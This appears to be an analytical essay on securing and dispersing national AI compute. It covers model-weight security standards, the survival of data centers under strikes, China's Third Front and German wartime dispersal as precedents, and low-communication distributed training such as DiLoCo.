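RAND's 2024 report ranks protection of model weights from Security Level 1, which stops amateurs, to Security Level 5 (SL5), which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. SL5 calls for a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, mathematical verification of key hardware and eight independent layers of security. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024, and SecurityWeek reported at the time that some of the measures could take five years to put in place.

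The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, published its first draft standard in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. They want American developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, is also a draft. It lists threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations.

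The task force's design places stricter zones, called weight enclaves, inside an air-gapped network. Any system that touches the weights of the most sensitive models must be in an enclave, and each enclave must be in a single building. Only tested and signed code can run there. Two authorized people must be present at all times in the physical zones that house the network, and hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave.

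The speed limit slows theft because model weights are so large. The draft sets no figure, but at one megabyte per second a thief would need 23 days to extract a 2 TB model. The same limit would slow the owner's backups, since a 14 TB checkpoint would take over five months to transfer. Staff would have to carry backups out on encrypted drives, as the draft requires for any transfer above the limit.

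RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a more limited design for sites that only run finished models. The design strictly separates parts of the system and uses data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that critical components behave as intended. RAND maintains that a developer could build such a site now with proven technology. Comer and Young's *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026) describes a similar approach that removes every unnecessary feature, leaving fixed software, no networking, few staff and a service that can be slow or intermittent.

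RAND once called such a site "currently not possible" and now considers it buildable, partly because the requirements are much lower. The site's software is fixed, which is acceptable for a military planning model that changes twice a year but not for researchers training new models, who change their code constantly. The design could keep a trailing state's finished models trustworthy during a conflict, but wouldn't help it catch up. RAND recommends such sites mainly for national security and emergency response.

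SL5 also puts more weight on preventing theft than a trailing state needs to. The 2024 benchmark puts security ahead of availability, so engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to an isolated system, even to fix a serious fault. A state that mainly fears disruption might reasonably relax that rule and spend less on shielding against electronic eavesdropping, while keeping the controls on code, data and equipment.

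### What isolation costs researchers

Isolation slows everyday research. Programmers in a weight enclave can't run edited code immediately, because each change must first be tested and signed. If writing, running and checking a change takes four hours and approval adds four more, a researcher who can't do other work while waiting completes half as many changes. Thiergart and colleagues limit this delay by letting AI systems run experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves, without full human review of the code.

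The restrictions on staff are also severe. At the highest level in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, employees who work on the most valuable research ideas need a security clearance or its equivalent, can't work remotely, face travel restrictions, and may have to live on site. No one may work in more than one of the most secret compartments, even though AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Thiergart, speaking about American companies, said that such compartments would bring "prohibitive productivity costs," that security clearances take too long, and that engineers don't want to move to data centers in the desert. American developers also depend heavily on foreign staff. This is probably less of a problem for China, which Thiergart credits with a much larger pool of talent.

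Researchers on an isolated network also lose outside services, including AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers. Some companies already accept part of this loss. *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (Haslam, 2026) reports that firms are limiting their use of outside models and that some rely on air-gapped servers. A leading developer loses little because it can run its own best model inside the isolated network. A trailing developer loses more if its researchers had been using the leader's stronger model.

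No reliable figure exists for how much these measures slow AI research. RAND's 2024 report found wide disagreement about the burden of its top two security levels, including whether access to the weights must shrink to a few dozen people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the burden only qualitatively, and their experts disagreed mainly about whether the protection justified it. Only one of the 20 participants in their workshop had expertise in AI research, so the people who would have to work under these rules had little say in the assessment.

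A trailing state could avoid much of the burden of isolation by isolating only the systems that would be hardest to repair after tampering. These include the backups and signing keys, the machines that build the training software, the controls for power and cooling, and the main cluster during a large training run. Researchers could test their ideas on less protected machines and send only finished code to the isolated systems. The leader's spies would probably learn a good deal about that research. They would find few ideas worth stealing, since the program is behind, but they might learn which systems to attack.

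## Spreading data centers over many sites

Backups and isolated networks protect software, but they don't stop a missile from destroying the chips. Spreading the chips over many sites can limit that loss, though how much depends mainly on how many sites the attacker can hit.

### The surviving share

Suppose a state divides its compute equally among N sites, and an attacker strikes k of them once each. A strike here means everything it takes to attack one site, whether that is a salvo of missiles or a team of saboteurs. If each strike has a chance p of disabling its site, the attacker disables kp sites on average, and the expected surviving share is

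1 − kp/N

If the attacker makes five strikes, each with an 80 percent chance of success, it disables four sites on average. A state with five sites then keeps 20 percent of its compute, while a state with 23 sites keeps 83 percent. The table shows other cases. In its second row, the attacker hits each site four or five times, so almost nothing survives.

| Sites | Strikes | Expected surviving share |
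|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20% |
| 5 | 23 | 0.1% |
| 23 | 5 | 83% |
| 23 | 10 | 65% |
| 23 | 23 | 20% |

An attacker who can reach all 23 sites brings the surviving share back down to 20 percent, but needs 23 strikes instead of five. Dispersal therefore helps only while adding a site costs the defender less than striking it costs the attacker.

In purely financial terms, dispersal may well cost the defender more than it costs the attacker to strike the added sites. Epoch AI estimates that the first working building at Huawei's Horinger campus has 42 megawatts of IT power and cost $1.6 billion. The state would buy the chips anyway, so only the extra cost of housing them separately matters. If that were 5 percent of the building's cost (an invented figure), each site would cost an extra $80 million. Ten American cruise missiles, at roughly $2 million each, would cost about a quarter of that.

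But attackers reach other limits before they run out of money. Stocks of long-range missiles are limited, each target needs up-to-date intelligence, and every additional strike on a nuclear power raises the risk of a wider war. For these reasons, the modelers who simulated the strikes doubted that even the United States could hit several dozen targets. A hacker faces few of these limits. If all the sites run the same software, malware that works at one will probably work at the rest with almost no extra effort.

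### How many sites, and how far apart

Each additional site helps less than the one before. Against five strikes, going from five sites to six raises the share of computing capacity that survives from 20 to 33 percent, but going from 22 to 23 adds less than one percentage point. A defender who expects only a few strikes has little reason to build dozens of sites.

More sites also make a total loss less likely. If the attacker strikes every site once, a state keeps 20 percent of its computing capacity on average, whether it has five sites or 23. But if the strikes succeed or fail independently, the chance of losing everything is 33 percent with five sites and under 1 percent with 23.

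The sites should also be similar in size, because an attacker will start with the largest. If five of the 23 sites held 60 percent of the compute, five strikes would leave 52 percent of the total instead of 83 percent.

The right distance between sites depends on the threat. A few kilometers is enough to keep one conventional warhead from damaging two sites, but may not put them on separate power lines. Greater distance does little against an enemy who aims at each site separately, as Iran did with Amazon's zones in the Emirates. It helps mainly by making sites less likely to share a power grid, though getting onto separate grids may take hundreds of kilometers.

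A defender must also decide whether each site should have its own power plant. A site with its own plant can keep running when the regional grid fails, but the plant adds cost and is easy to find and hit.

### Shared points of failure

The formula assumes that the attacker has to disable each site separately. If 23 sites draw their power from only five regional grids, an attacker with five strikes can target the grids instead. If each strike still has an 80 percent chance of success and the sites are divided evenly among the grids, the surviving share falls from 83 percent to 20 percent once backup generators run out of fuel, the same as if the state had built only five sites.

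Fiber routes can have the same weakness. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study of China's data centers for an Estonian think tank, describes how data from Qingyang, a computing center in Gansu province, travels west to Lanzhou and then southeast to Xi'an before reaching the east. An attacker who cut the cables at Lanzhou might isolate Qingyang without attacking the site itself. Its chips could still work on a job that fits within the site, but they couldn't serve users in the east or join a larger run. China has built more than 70 data links between its computing hubs and other key regions, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). These links should provide some detours, but it is unclear from that count how many of them run through the same ducts.

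Software can disable distant sites without physical damage. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) describes how a software fault at an Amazon data center in northern Virginia disrupted banking, logistics and government operations in October 2025. The fault was accidental, but a saboteur could look for a similar one.

China may be creating a shared weakness of this kind. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that a national platform for monitoring and dispatching computing work had connected about 72 percent of the country's AI compute by March 2026. A test version at a laboratory in Shenzhen displays real-time data on computing resources across the country, according to China Daily (2026). A data center can presumably keep working if the platform fails, so the platform is a smaller danger than a shared grid. But a spy with access to it could learn the location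 and workload of much of China's compute, and a hacker might be able to send harmful jobs to many sites.

Using different equipment at each site makes the sites less likely to fail from the same cause, but it also makes it harder for a surviving site to take over the work of one lost in an attack. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's finding that some tasks can't be transferred between eastern and western data centers because their software and hardware differ.

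### What dispersal costs

The most serious loss from dispersal is the ability to train large models. If the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China were divided evenly, five sites would have 360,000 each, while 23 sites would have 78,000 each, about 5 percent of the number at Colossus 2, the largest American site. Europe already has this problem. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* describes European chips as split among clusters that are each too small for frontier work unless developers can train across several of them. Networks that connect distant sites can restore some of this ability.

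Many small sites also need more spare parts than a few large ones, because each must keep enough for an unusually high number of failures. Suppose an average of five cooling pumps fail across the whole program in the time it takes to get new ones. A single large site needs nine spares to have at least a 95 percent chance of not running out. If the same pumps are divided among five sites, each site needs three spares for the same chance, or 15 in total. With 23 sites, each needs one, or 23 in total. Trucks can move parts between sites, which reduces the number of extra spares needed, but they are less reliable in a war.

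Spreading data centers over more sites also requires more staff. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people. If every site needs at least ten such posts, five sites need at least 250 people and 23 sites need at least 1,150. China would struggle to find them in remote areas. In the ChinaTalk article *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, Irene and Nick cite a 2021 industry report that placed 87.5 percent of the country's data center specialists in its northern, eastern and southern regions. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* adds that many western data centers also lacked fiber, so their operators had to pay more to move data. According to Hanso, renting a private line of one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan ($22,000) a month, which is three-quarters of the total cost of some computing tasks.

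Air defense also covers many sites less well than a few. Suppose a state has 20 missile batteries. It can give four to each of five sites, but with 23 sites it has only one for each of 20 and none for the other three. Suppose also that four batteries reduce a strike's chance of success from 80 to 30 percent, while one battery reduces it only to 70. Against five strikes, the state with five sites now keeps 70 percent of its compute. The state with 23 sites keeps 83 percent if the attacker strikes the undefended sites first. Strong air defense can therefore remove most of the advantage of dispersal, which in this invented example falls from 63 percentage points to 13. A state with weak air defenses gains more from spreading out.

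### How dispersed Chinese compute already is

China's national East Data, West Compute program, launched in February 2022, sounds like dispersal. It aims to process data from the crowded east in western regions with more land and energy. The plan names eight hubs containing ten clusters of data centers. Four hubs are in less developed regions: Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. The other four are around Beijing, around Shanghai, in the Guangzhou–Hong Kong area, and around the inland cities of Chengdu and Chongqing.

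More than 80 percent of China's AI compute was in the eight hubs in March 2026, according to official figures reported by CGTN. The national total was 1.88 million petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second). An H100 delivers about one petaflop at the precision used in that count, so the total is close to ChinaTalk's separate estimate of 1.8 million H100-equivalents. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that the total had risen to about 2.2 million petaflops by June, up 177 percent in a year.

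Each hub covers a large region with many sites. Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a joint report by an intelligence company and an American policy group, identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers. Of these, 106 were operating and the rest had only been announced. Every region except Tibet had at least one, but ten regions together had more than half. The number of sites is weak evidence of how compute is divided among them, and outsiders can't measure that division well. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 large sites in Epoch AI's data are Chinese. If the five largest Chinese sites held a quarter of China's compute, which is only a guess, one strike on each with an 80 percent chance of success would on average leave 80 percent of the country's compute intact.

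Much of China's compute is still in the east. Irene and Nick cite a government research institute's 2025 ranking of provinces and major cities, in which Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu come first, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. They argue that companies mostly build on the outskirts of rich eastern cities. This is convenient for customers but leaves many sites near the coast, where American ships and aircraft can reach them more easily.

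The western hubs are nevertheless growing quickly. Guizhou's computing capacity nearly tripled in 2025 to more than 150 exaflops, according to China Daily (2026). AI accounts for over 90 percent of that capacity. The province has 50 data centers built or under construction. If Guizhou counts its compute the same way the central government does, it had 8 or 9 percent of the national total.

In Inner Mongolia, individual sites are getting larger. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at its new site there and use them to run models, not train them, according to TechNode (2026). Epoch AI forecasts a new building at Horinger with the same type of chip. At the performance Epoch AI assumes, DeepSeek's order would equal about 78,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as the whole Horinger campus has today. These chips would be only part of DeepSeek's site, which The Next Web places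 at Ulanqab. Ulanqab, Horinger and Alibaba's Zhangbei site are all within about 400 kilometers of Beijing, to its west and northwest, so they may share power lines or fiber routes.

The state telecom company China Mobile is also building gigawatt-scale parks. Official plans call for 9,800 exaflops nationwide by 2030, more than four times the June total. Most of that compute hasn't been built yet, so the government could still choose to spread it out. If it lets companies build ever larger parks instead, China's compute will become less dispersed than it is now.

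After an attack, engineers could move surviving chips into empty space in the western data centers instead of waiting for new buildings. Hanso reports that tenants were using only 34 to 41 percent of the racks in three western clusters, among them Zhongwei in Ningxia. MERICS's *Oceans of data lift all boats* found that Zhongwei's data centers were already two-thirds idle in 2021. However, many of the empty racks were built for ordinary servers, and AI racks would need far more power and cooling than these buildings can supply without refitting.

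### Cheap power or security

Cheap power and regional development explain the program better than fear of attack. Irene and Nick trace it to planners who wanted to use western energy and bring industry to poorer provinces. Green electricity in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.35 yuan ($0.05) per kilowatt-hour, and outside air can cool data centers for nearly ten months a year.

Chinese officials do consider security. Opalinski (2026), in *« Données à l’Est, calcul à l’Ouest »*, a French study of the program, lists tighter state control of critical infrastructure among its aims and notes that Chinese officials have described compute as security infrastructure for "extreme scenarios." China's data chief, Liu Liehong, has acknowledged that concentrating computing resources creates security challenges as well as efficiencies, according to South China Morning Post's *China is spending billions on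 a national computing network*. But planners put three of the eight hubs around coastal cities and welcomed gigawatt sites, so missiles were probably not their main concern.

The economic case for moving west is weaker than the planners assumed. They justified the program by saying that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, a figure that excludes the chips and the building. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria, whom Irene and Nick cite, estimates that electricity is only about 5 percent of the total cost of a large AI site over three years. The Horinger site, for example, cost $6.4 billion to build and equip, while running its 170 megawatts of computers nonstop for three years at Inner Mongolia's electricity price would cost about $220 million, not counting cooling.

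Even if electricity cost twice as much at a safer site, the total cost of a data center would rise by only 3 or 4 percent. China could therefore choose sites for their safety without spending much more overall, as long as the local grid had enough spare power. Finding skilled staff and laying fiber would be harder. China moved industry inland on a far larger scale in the 1960s because it feared war.

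## What China's Third Front paid to disperse its industry

In April 1964 the General Staff of the Chinese army warned that most of the country's industry was in 14 large coastal cities, where air raids or a nuclear strike could destroy it. Mao Zedong responded with the Third Front, a secret campaign to build a second industrial base in the mountainous interior. Batson (2020), in *China’s security fears and the Cold War economy*, describes it as a crash program and dates it to roughly 1964 to 1973, though some projects continued into the 1980s. The name comes from a division of the country into three zones. The First Front was mainly the coast, the Second lay behind it, and the Third was the remote southwest and later also the northwest.

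Mao's colleagues hesitated at first and wanted only surveys and plans for a few projects, according to Made in China Journal. His previous industrial campaign, the Great Leap Forward, had ended in a famine that killed tens of millions of people. His colleagues gave way in August 1964, when American attacks on North Vietnam made them fear a war with the United States. In *Mao's Third Front*, Meyskens describes an August 19 report that banned new industrial projects in 15 large cities, required builders to hide all new ones in the mountains, and ordered factories, universities and research institutes to move inland. Meyskens also argues that Mao used the foreign threat to overcome his colleagues' resistance, so fear of attack may not have been his only motive.

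Meyskens counts about 15 million workers who took part and nearly 400 state firms that moved from coastal cities. Fan and Zou (2017), in *Industrialization from Scratch*, report that the Third Front region received about 40 percent of China's industrial investment in these years but had about 20 percent of its population. Coastal provinces also moved factories into their own hills, in what became known as the Small Third Front. Naughton, in *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years*, reports that at least 100,000 people worked for Shanghai factories in southern Anhui alone.

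The total cost is less certain. Meyskens's book gives 20.5 billion yuan, probably a slip for 205 billion. Naughton quotes a Chinese economist who lamented in the early 1980s that the country had wasted 100 billion on the campaign.

### How the costs arose

Planners wanted plants to be "dispersed, hidden, close to the mountains, and when necessary, in caves," and some officials took this to extremes. Fan and Zou write that a search team first chose western Hunan for the Second Automobile Works, one of the largest projects, but then worried that its valleys weren't steep enough. The planners settled on Shiyan in Hubei, where builders spread the plant among several valleys. Parts that would cross a factory floor in an ordinary plant presumably had to travel between valleys.

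Naughton reports that the works produced very few trucks in the mountains and eventually moved to the city of Wuhan. China lost more than the money it spent on the site, because the best workers at its only real car factory had competed to go there, and some of the country's most sophisticated machinery had gone there too.

Most plants stood near a railway, but the southwest needed new lines through very rough country. Building the line from Chengdu to Kunming killed 2,100 workers. Crews had to rebuild many sections to correct design errors, and the builders of the modern line abandoned about a quarter of the original route.

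Haste made such errors more likely. Mao kept pressing for earlier deadlines, saying he couldn't sleep peacefully otherwise. *Mao's Secret Factories in Cold War China* (Lüthi 2020), a review of Meyskens's book, describes officials who made extravagant promises about speed to win scarce resources. Some let surveying, planning and construction proceed at once, so engineers might discover a problem with a site only after they had built on it. At the Hailin Bearing Factory, 80 kilometers from the city of Tianshui, the local water turned out to be contaminated, and trucks had to bring in drinking water from then on. Fan and Zou add that many projects ran several times over budget and years behind schedule.

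Some plants were still partly idle long afterwards. Naughton's 1988 article *The Third Front* reports that in 1985 the steelworks at Jiuquan in Gansu and Shuicheng in Guizhou together made 1.1 million tons of pig iron but only about 41,000 tons of steel, so they turned hardly any of their iron into steel. Guizhou was also supposed to become a center of military electronics, but the project ran into immense obstacles, and many of its firms later moved to the suburbs of the provincial capital or to Shenzhen on the coast.

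When Naughton began his research in 1982, the campaign was still half secret and he had no official accounts to work from, so he copied every mention of a Third Front project he found onto an index card, collecting more than a hundred. He concluded in 1988 that the campaign had done more far-reaching harm to China's economic development than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution. In 2024 he wrote that many of the plants had produced nothing.

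Meyskens is less severe. Lüthi reports his estimate that about half the projects were economically viable, while the rest were failures or military plants that are now obsolete. If the unviable half used half the money, Fan and Zou's 40 percent figure crudely implies that about a fifth of China's industrial investment over roughly a decade went into plants of no lasting economic value.

### The underground reactor at Fuling

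The costs were highest where builders went underground, as at Plant 816 near Fuling, in what is now Chongqing. In 1966 China's only complex for making weapons plutonium was in the desert at Jiuquan, and the government decided to build Plant 816 as a duplicate inside a mountain. *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang, 2017) reconstructs the project's history from Chinese sources.

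Construction at Fuling began in February 1967. The rock was extremely hard, and the digging went so slowly that in 1968 the government ordered another duplicate, Plant 821, above ground in a ravine near Guangyuan in Sichuan. Work there began in October 1969, and the reactor started up in December 1973, a little over four years later. Work at Fuling continued until the government suspended the project in June 1982, after more than 15 years. By then workers had finished about 85 percent of the civil engineering and installed over 60 percent of the equipment. The government cancelled the plant two years later without ever having loaded fuel into the reactor.

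More than 60,000 soldiers and scientists worked on the cave complex, and at least 70 people died, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Workers dug about 1.5 million cubic meters out of the mountain to make caves with an area of 104,000 square meters and a main hall some 70 meters high. The designers reportedly meant the complex to withstand a one-megaton hydrogen bomb exploding in the air. It cost about 740 million yuan, more than the 638 million that China spent on Liujiaxia, a large hydroelectric dam on the Yellow River. Its 150-meter exhaust stack, on top of the mountain, left it partly visible.

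Neither duplicate was ready in March 1969, when Chinese and Soviet troops fought on the border and Beijing feared that Moscow would attack its nuclear sites. Until the end of 1973, the Soviet Union could have stopped China's plutonium production by destroying one reactor. After that it would have had to destroy two. The second was at Plant 821, which had no rock above it. Zhang estimates that Plant 821 made about 1.4 tons of plutonium, or 40 percent of China's total. China began building other underground reactors in the same period but didn't finish any of them.

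The new sites also competed for experienced staff. In November 1969 the government divided the Jiuquan reactor's employees into three groups. A small group stayed to keep the reactor running, the largest went to Guangyuan, and the third went to Fuling, where no reactor ever operated. Their experience was useful at Guangyuan, where the new reactor reached full power in ten months, compared with more than eight years for the Jiuquan reactor.

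Swegle and Yeaw (2021), in *China's Historical Plutonium Production*, blame the cancellation of Plant 816 on the delays in building underground. Zhang puts more weight on the government's shift from military to civilian production after 1978. Because of that shift, Plant 821 stopped making plutonium for weapons in the 1980s, so Plant 816 would probably have had a short working life even if softer rock had allowed faster construction.

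### Local growth and insurance against war

The inland regions did gain from the campaign in the long run. Planners had chosen sites for their rough ground and closeness to an existing railway, with little regard for economic promise. Fan and Zou could therefore compare otherwise similar places that received more or less investment. Where Third Front plants employed one percentage point more of the local workforce in 1985, private manufacturers employed about 2.1 points more in 2004. That is a large effect, since private manufacturers employed only 2.7 percent of the workforce in the average place they studied. Local private firms were also about 10 percent more productive. Fan and Zou think the big state plants passed on skills and knowledge to new firms nearby.

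However, the money would probably have produced more elsewhere. Firms in the Third Front region were much less productive than firms in the rest of China, and the benefits to their neighbors were no larger in the poorest places than in others. Fan and Zou conclude that the campaign likely helped people in the interior but hurt the national economy.

Defenders of the Third Front reply that it was meant to prepare China for war, not to be efficient. Chen Donglin, a Chinese historian whom Meyskens cites, argues that the leaders had to prepare for war even if it was unlikely, because ignoring the danger would have meant gambling with the nation's fate. Mao also had precedents in mind, including 1941 and 1942, when the Soviet Union had to move more than a third of the arms industry in its western regions eastward while German armies advanced. He wanted China to be ready before a war began.

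Chen is right that the absence of war doesn't prove the spending was a mistake. Lüthi thinks Chinese leaders exaggerated the danger, partly because the Soviet Union deliberately frightened them in 1969, but they couldn't be sure of that at the time. A better test is whether the Third Front would have helped if war had come, which Naughton doubts. Small, half-finished machinery plants in remote places might not have survived a nuclear attack, and they could have contributed little to a war even if they had.

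China could probably have bought much of the same protection for less. Fan and Zou find that Third Front planners put little industry in the Sichuan Basin, a large, fairly flat area deep in the interior. A factory there would have been about as safe from invasion as one in the nearby mountains, because both places were far from the coast and the Soviet border. The mountains gave extra protection against bombing, but they also accounted for much of the cost.

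### German aircraft factories under attack

Germany dispersed its aircraft industry during World War II, so its experience gives some idea of how much dispersal helps under bombing. Even before the war, German planners limited the size of new factory buildings to about 7,000 square meters. When Allied bombers concentrated on the aircraft industry in 1943 and early 1944, the Germans split production among many more sites.

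German aircraft output held up well for a time. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), compiled from German records and interviews, counts nearly 40,000 aircraft in 1944, compared with about 15,600 in 1942. Dispersal doesn't explain the increase, because Germany also had unused capacity and switched to smaller aircraft, but it helped keep the factories working.

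Dispersal still caused large production losses. The Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* estimates that the bombing reduced German production by some 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944. About half of the loss came from damage to the plants and half from dispersal and the resulting inefficiency. The 9,000 aircraft lost through dispersal equal 6,000 a year, or 15 percent of Germany's 1944 output. The Survey's investigators thought that the total loss would probably have been as large or larger without dispersal, so they weren't confident that dispersal had brought a big net gain.

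Germany also lost production when it moved factories underground. *Reports on German Science and Industry* (1947) attributes a drop in output in 1944 at eleven factories making Daimler-Benz aircraft engines to their dispersal underground. Dispersed factories also depended on trains to carry parts between them. Allied bombers wrecked the railways in the last months of the war, and the Survey judged that this attack did more than any other to bring down the German economy.

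### What would be different for data centers

A data center needs far less freight than a factory. At 72 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips fill about 1,400 racks. If each rack weighs a ton and a half, the whole cluster comes to about 2,100 tons, less than the iron that the Jiuquan and Shuicheng works made in a day. Transformers and chillers add to the load and need good roads, but apart from spares and replacements they arrive only once. After that the site mostly needs electricity, cooling and fiber, which also carries its output. A state that put its clusters in remote valleys would therefore avoid the constant hauling of coal, steel and parts that burdened the Third Front.

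Researchers can also stay in the city and use distant chips over the network, so dispersal needn't move a country's best engineers away from home as it did in the 1960s. Each site would still need technicians, and under the strictest security rules some researchers would have to live nearby.

Dispersing data centers would bring much the same construction costs and hasty mistakes as the Third Front did. Mountain sites need roads and power lines, and builders in a hurry will sometimes choose a place without enough power or water. China's half-empty western data centers suggest that officials can choose bad sites even when fear of war isn't rushing them. In 2024 the Communist Party resolved to develop a "strategic hinterland" with backups for key industries. Some call the plan a new Third Front, the South China Morning Post reports, although its main purpose seems to be economic security.

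Delay would do more harm to an AI program than it did to China's heavy industry. Suppose a state spends four years, about as long as Plant 821 took, building a shelter large enough for all its current compute. If its compute doubles every nine months, it will have forty times as much when the shelter opens, and the shelter will hold only 2.5 percent of it. The share would be higher if the shelter's power and cooling could support newer chips, which pack more computing power into the same space.

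Fiber makes up for distance only when each site can do its work alone. Developers who split one training run among several sites face a problem like the Shiyan truck factory's, because each site has to wait for what the others produce.

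## Training one model across distant sites

At each step of a training run, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors. Each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so chips that share a run must exchange results before any of them can continue. A large run takes hundreds of thousands of steps or more.

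Exchanging results takes longer between distant sites than inside one building, because the data has farther to travel and long cables usually carry less of it. Engineers can make the links so fast that the delay hardly matters, or change the training method so that the sites exchange results less often.

How well a divided run survives an attack depends partly on how engineers share out the work. Large runs usually combine several methods:

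- **Data parallelism.** Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The groups average their gradients at the end of every step.
- **Pipeline parallelism.** Each group holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the group with the next layers.
- **Tensor parallelism.** Several chips share the calculation within a single layer and exchange results many times per step.

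*GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese study of training across data centers, rules out tensor parallelism between sites because it sends too much data too often. It favors pipeline parallelism, which sends less. But if an attack destroys one site in a pipeline, the run stops until engineers load that site's layers of the model from a checkpoint onto other chips. With data parallelism, every site has the whole model, so the remaining sites can carry on.

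### Epoch AI's network of 23 sites

The most detailed public plan for long-distance training with an exchange at every step is in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* It imagines a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined in a ring by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The run would use about 3.7 million chips and 100 times as much computation as Grok 4. Epoch AI works out the timing as follows:

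1. The model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days.
2. Beyond about 1.1 billion tokens, making the batch bigger brings little benefit. At that size the run needs 1.8 million steps, which leaves about 5 seconds for each.
3. If the exchange is to add no more than 5 percent to the training time, it must take under 250 milliseconds.
4. A signal needs 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Sending the gradients takes most of the remaining time, even over links that carry 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second. The total is about 220 milliseconds.

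Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Yet the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centers. Most of the network's cost would come from burying the cable, at about $53,000 per kilometer.

A trailing state training a smaller model would need much less network capacity. With the same five-second steps, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 83 terabits per second, 1/72 of the capacity in Epoch AI's plan. Two pairs of fibers could carry that, compared with about 120 pairs in that plan.

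The result depends heavily on the large batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from research on smaller runs. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3 used at most 63 million tokens per batch. At that size, the imagined cluster would finish each step in about 0.28 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange would make training take 80 percent longer. The plan also assumes that engineers have already worked out how to coordinate the chips within each site.

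In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic about distance than Epoch AI. They simulated a 175-billion-parameter model training on 8,192 chips divided between two data centers. With H100 chips and ordinary fiber, training took about 26 times as long at 1,000 kilometers as at 300 meters. They recommend distances of 10 to 100 kilometers. Their results differ from Epoch AI's mainly because of how the software sends the gradients. In the simulation, the chips exchange gradients layer by layer in many small messages, each delayed by the distance, while Epoch AI assumes one large exchange per step. The study comes from Corning, which makes fiber and would benefit from demand for the faster hollow-core type that the study recommends.

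Real tests suggest that good software can overcome much of the problem. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart in May 2025.

Epoch AI designed its network to use available electricity rather than to survive an attack, so it chose sites near gas power plants with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A state that feared attack would also want spare routes between its sites. These would make the network more expensive, but even at three times the price it would add less than 2 percent to the cost of construction.

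### Training with fewer exchanges

The best-known method of low-communication training is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its local training has moved every weight.
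4. The sites average these movements, use the average to update the shared model, and begin the next round from there.

Leaving out one refinement, the update is

θ_new = θ_old − η × (1/M) × Σ(θ_old − θ_m)

Here θ_old is the weights at the start of the round, θ_m is the weights that site m reached, M is the number of sites, and η sets the size of the update. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average movement is 0.08, so with η set to 1 the new weight is 0.92. Adding momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the next one, gives much better models than plain averaging.

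According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), each site in the original DiLoCo experiments took up to 500 training steps between exchanges. This cut the data sent by a factor of up to 500, with only a small loss in the model's performance. Later versions need even less bandwidth because they round each number to 4 bits and send the model in pieces while the chips keep working.

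The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them doesn't fully correct this. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one group of chips to eight hurt the model's performance as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. At that rate, eight sites would achieve only as much as five or six equal sites that exchanged results at every step.

Standard tests of pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) may also miss some of the damage. Acker, Becker and colleagues (*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, 2025) trained a 550-million-parameter model with DiLoCo and then fine-tuned it to answer questions. It scored 24.7 percent on a four-choice test, about the score expected from guessing, while the same model scored 33 percent after standard training. Switching to standard training for the later stages didn't help. But the model was tiny, and other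 research has found that DiLoCo's disadvantage shrinks as models grow.

Low-communication training still needs reasonably good links. In *GeoMesh*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) tested DiLoCo, a low-communication method, on four GPUs with simulated long-distance links of under one gigabit per second. The GPUs exchanged results only every 50 steps but still spent 65.8 percent of their time on the exchange.

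### Decoupled DiLoCo

In the original DiLoCo, every site waits for the slowest one at the end of each round, so one failure can hold up the whole run. In April 2026, Google published a version that removes the wait (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). It divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains a full copy of the model. A program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, collects the learners' updates and sends back the merged result.

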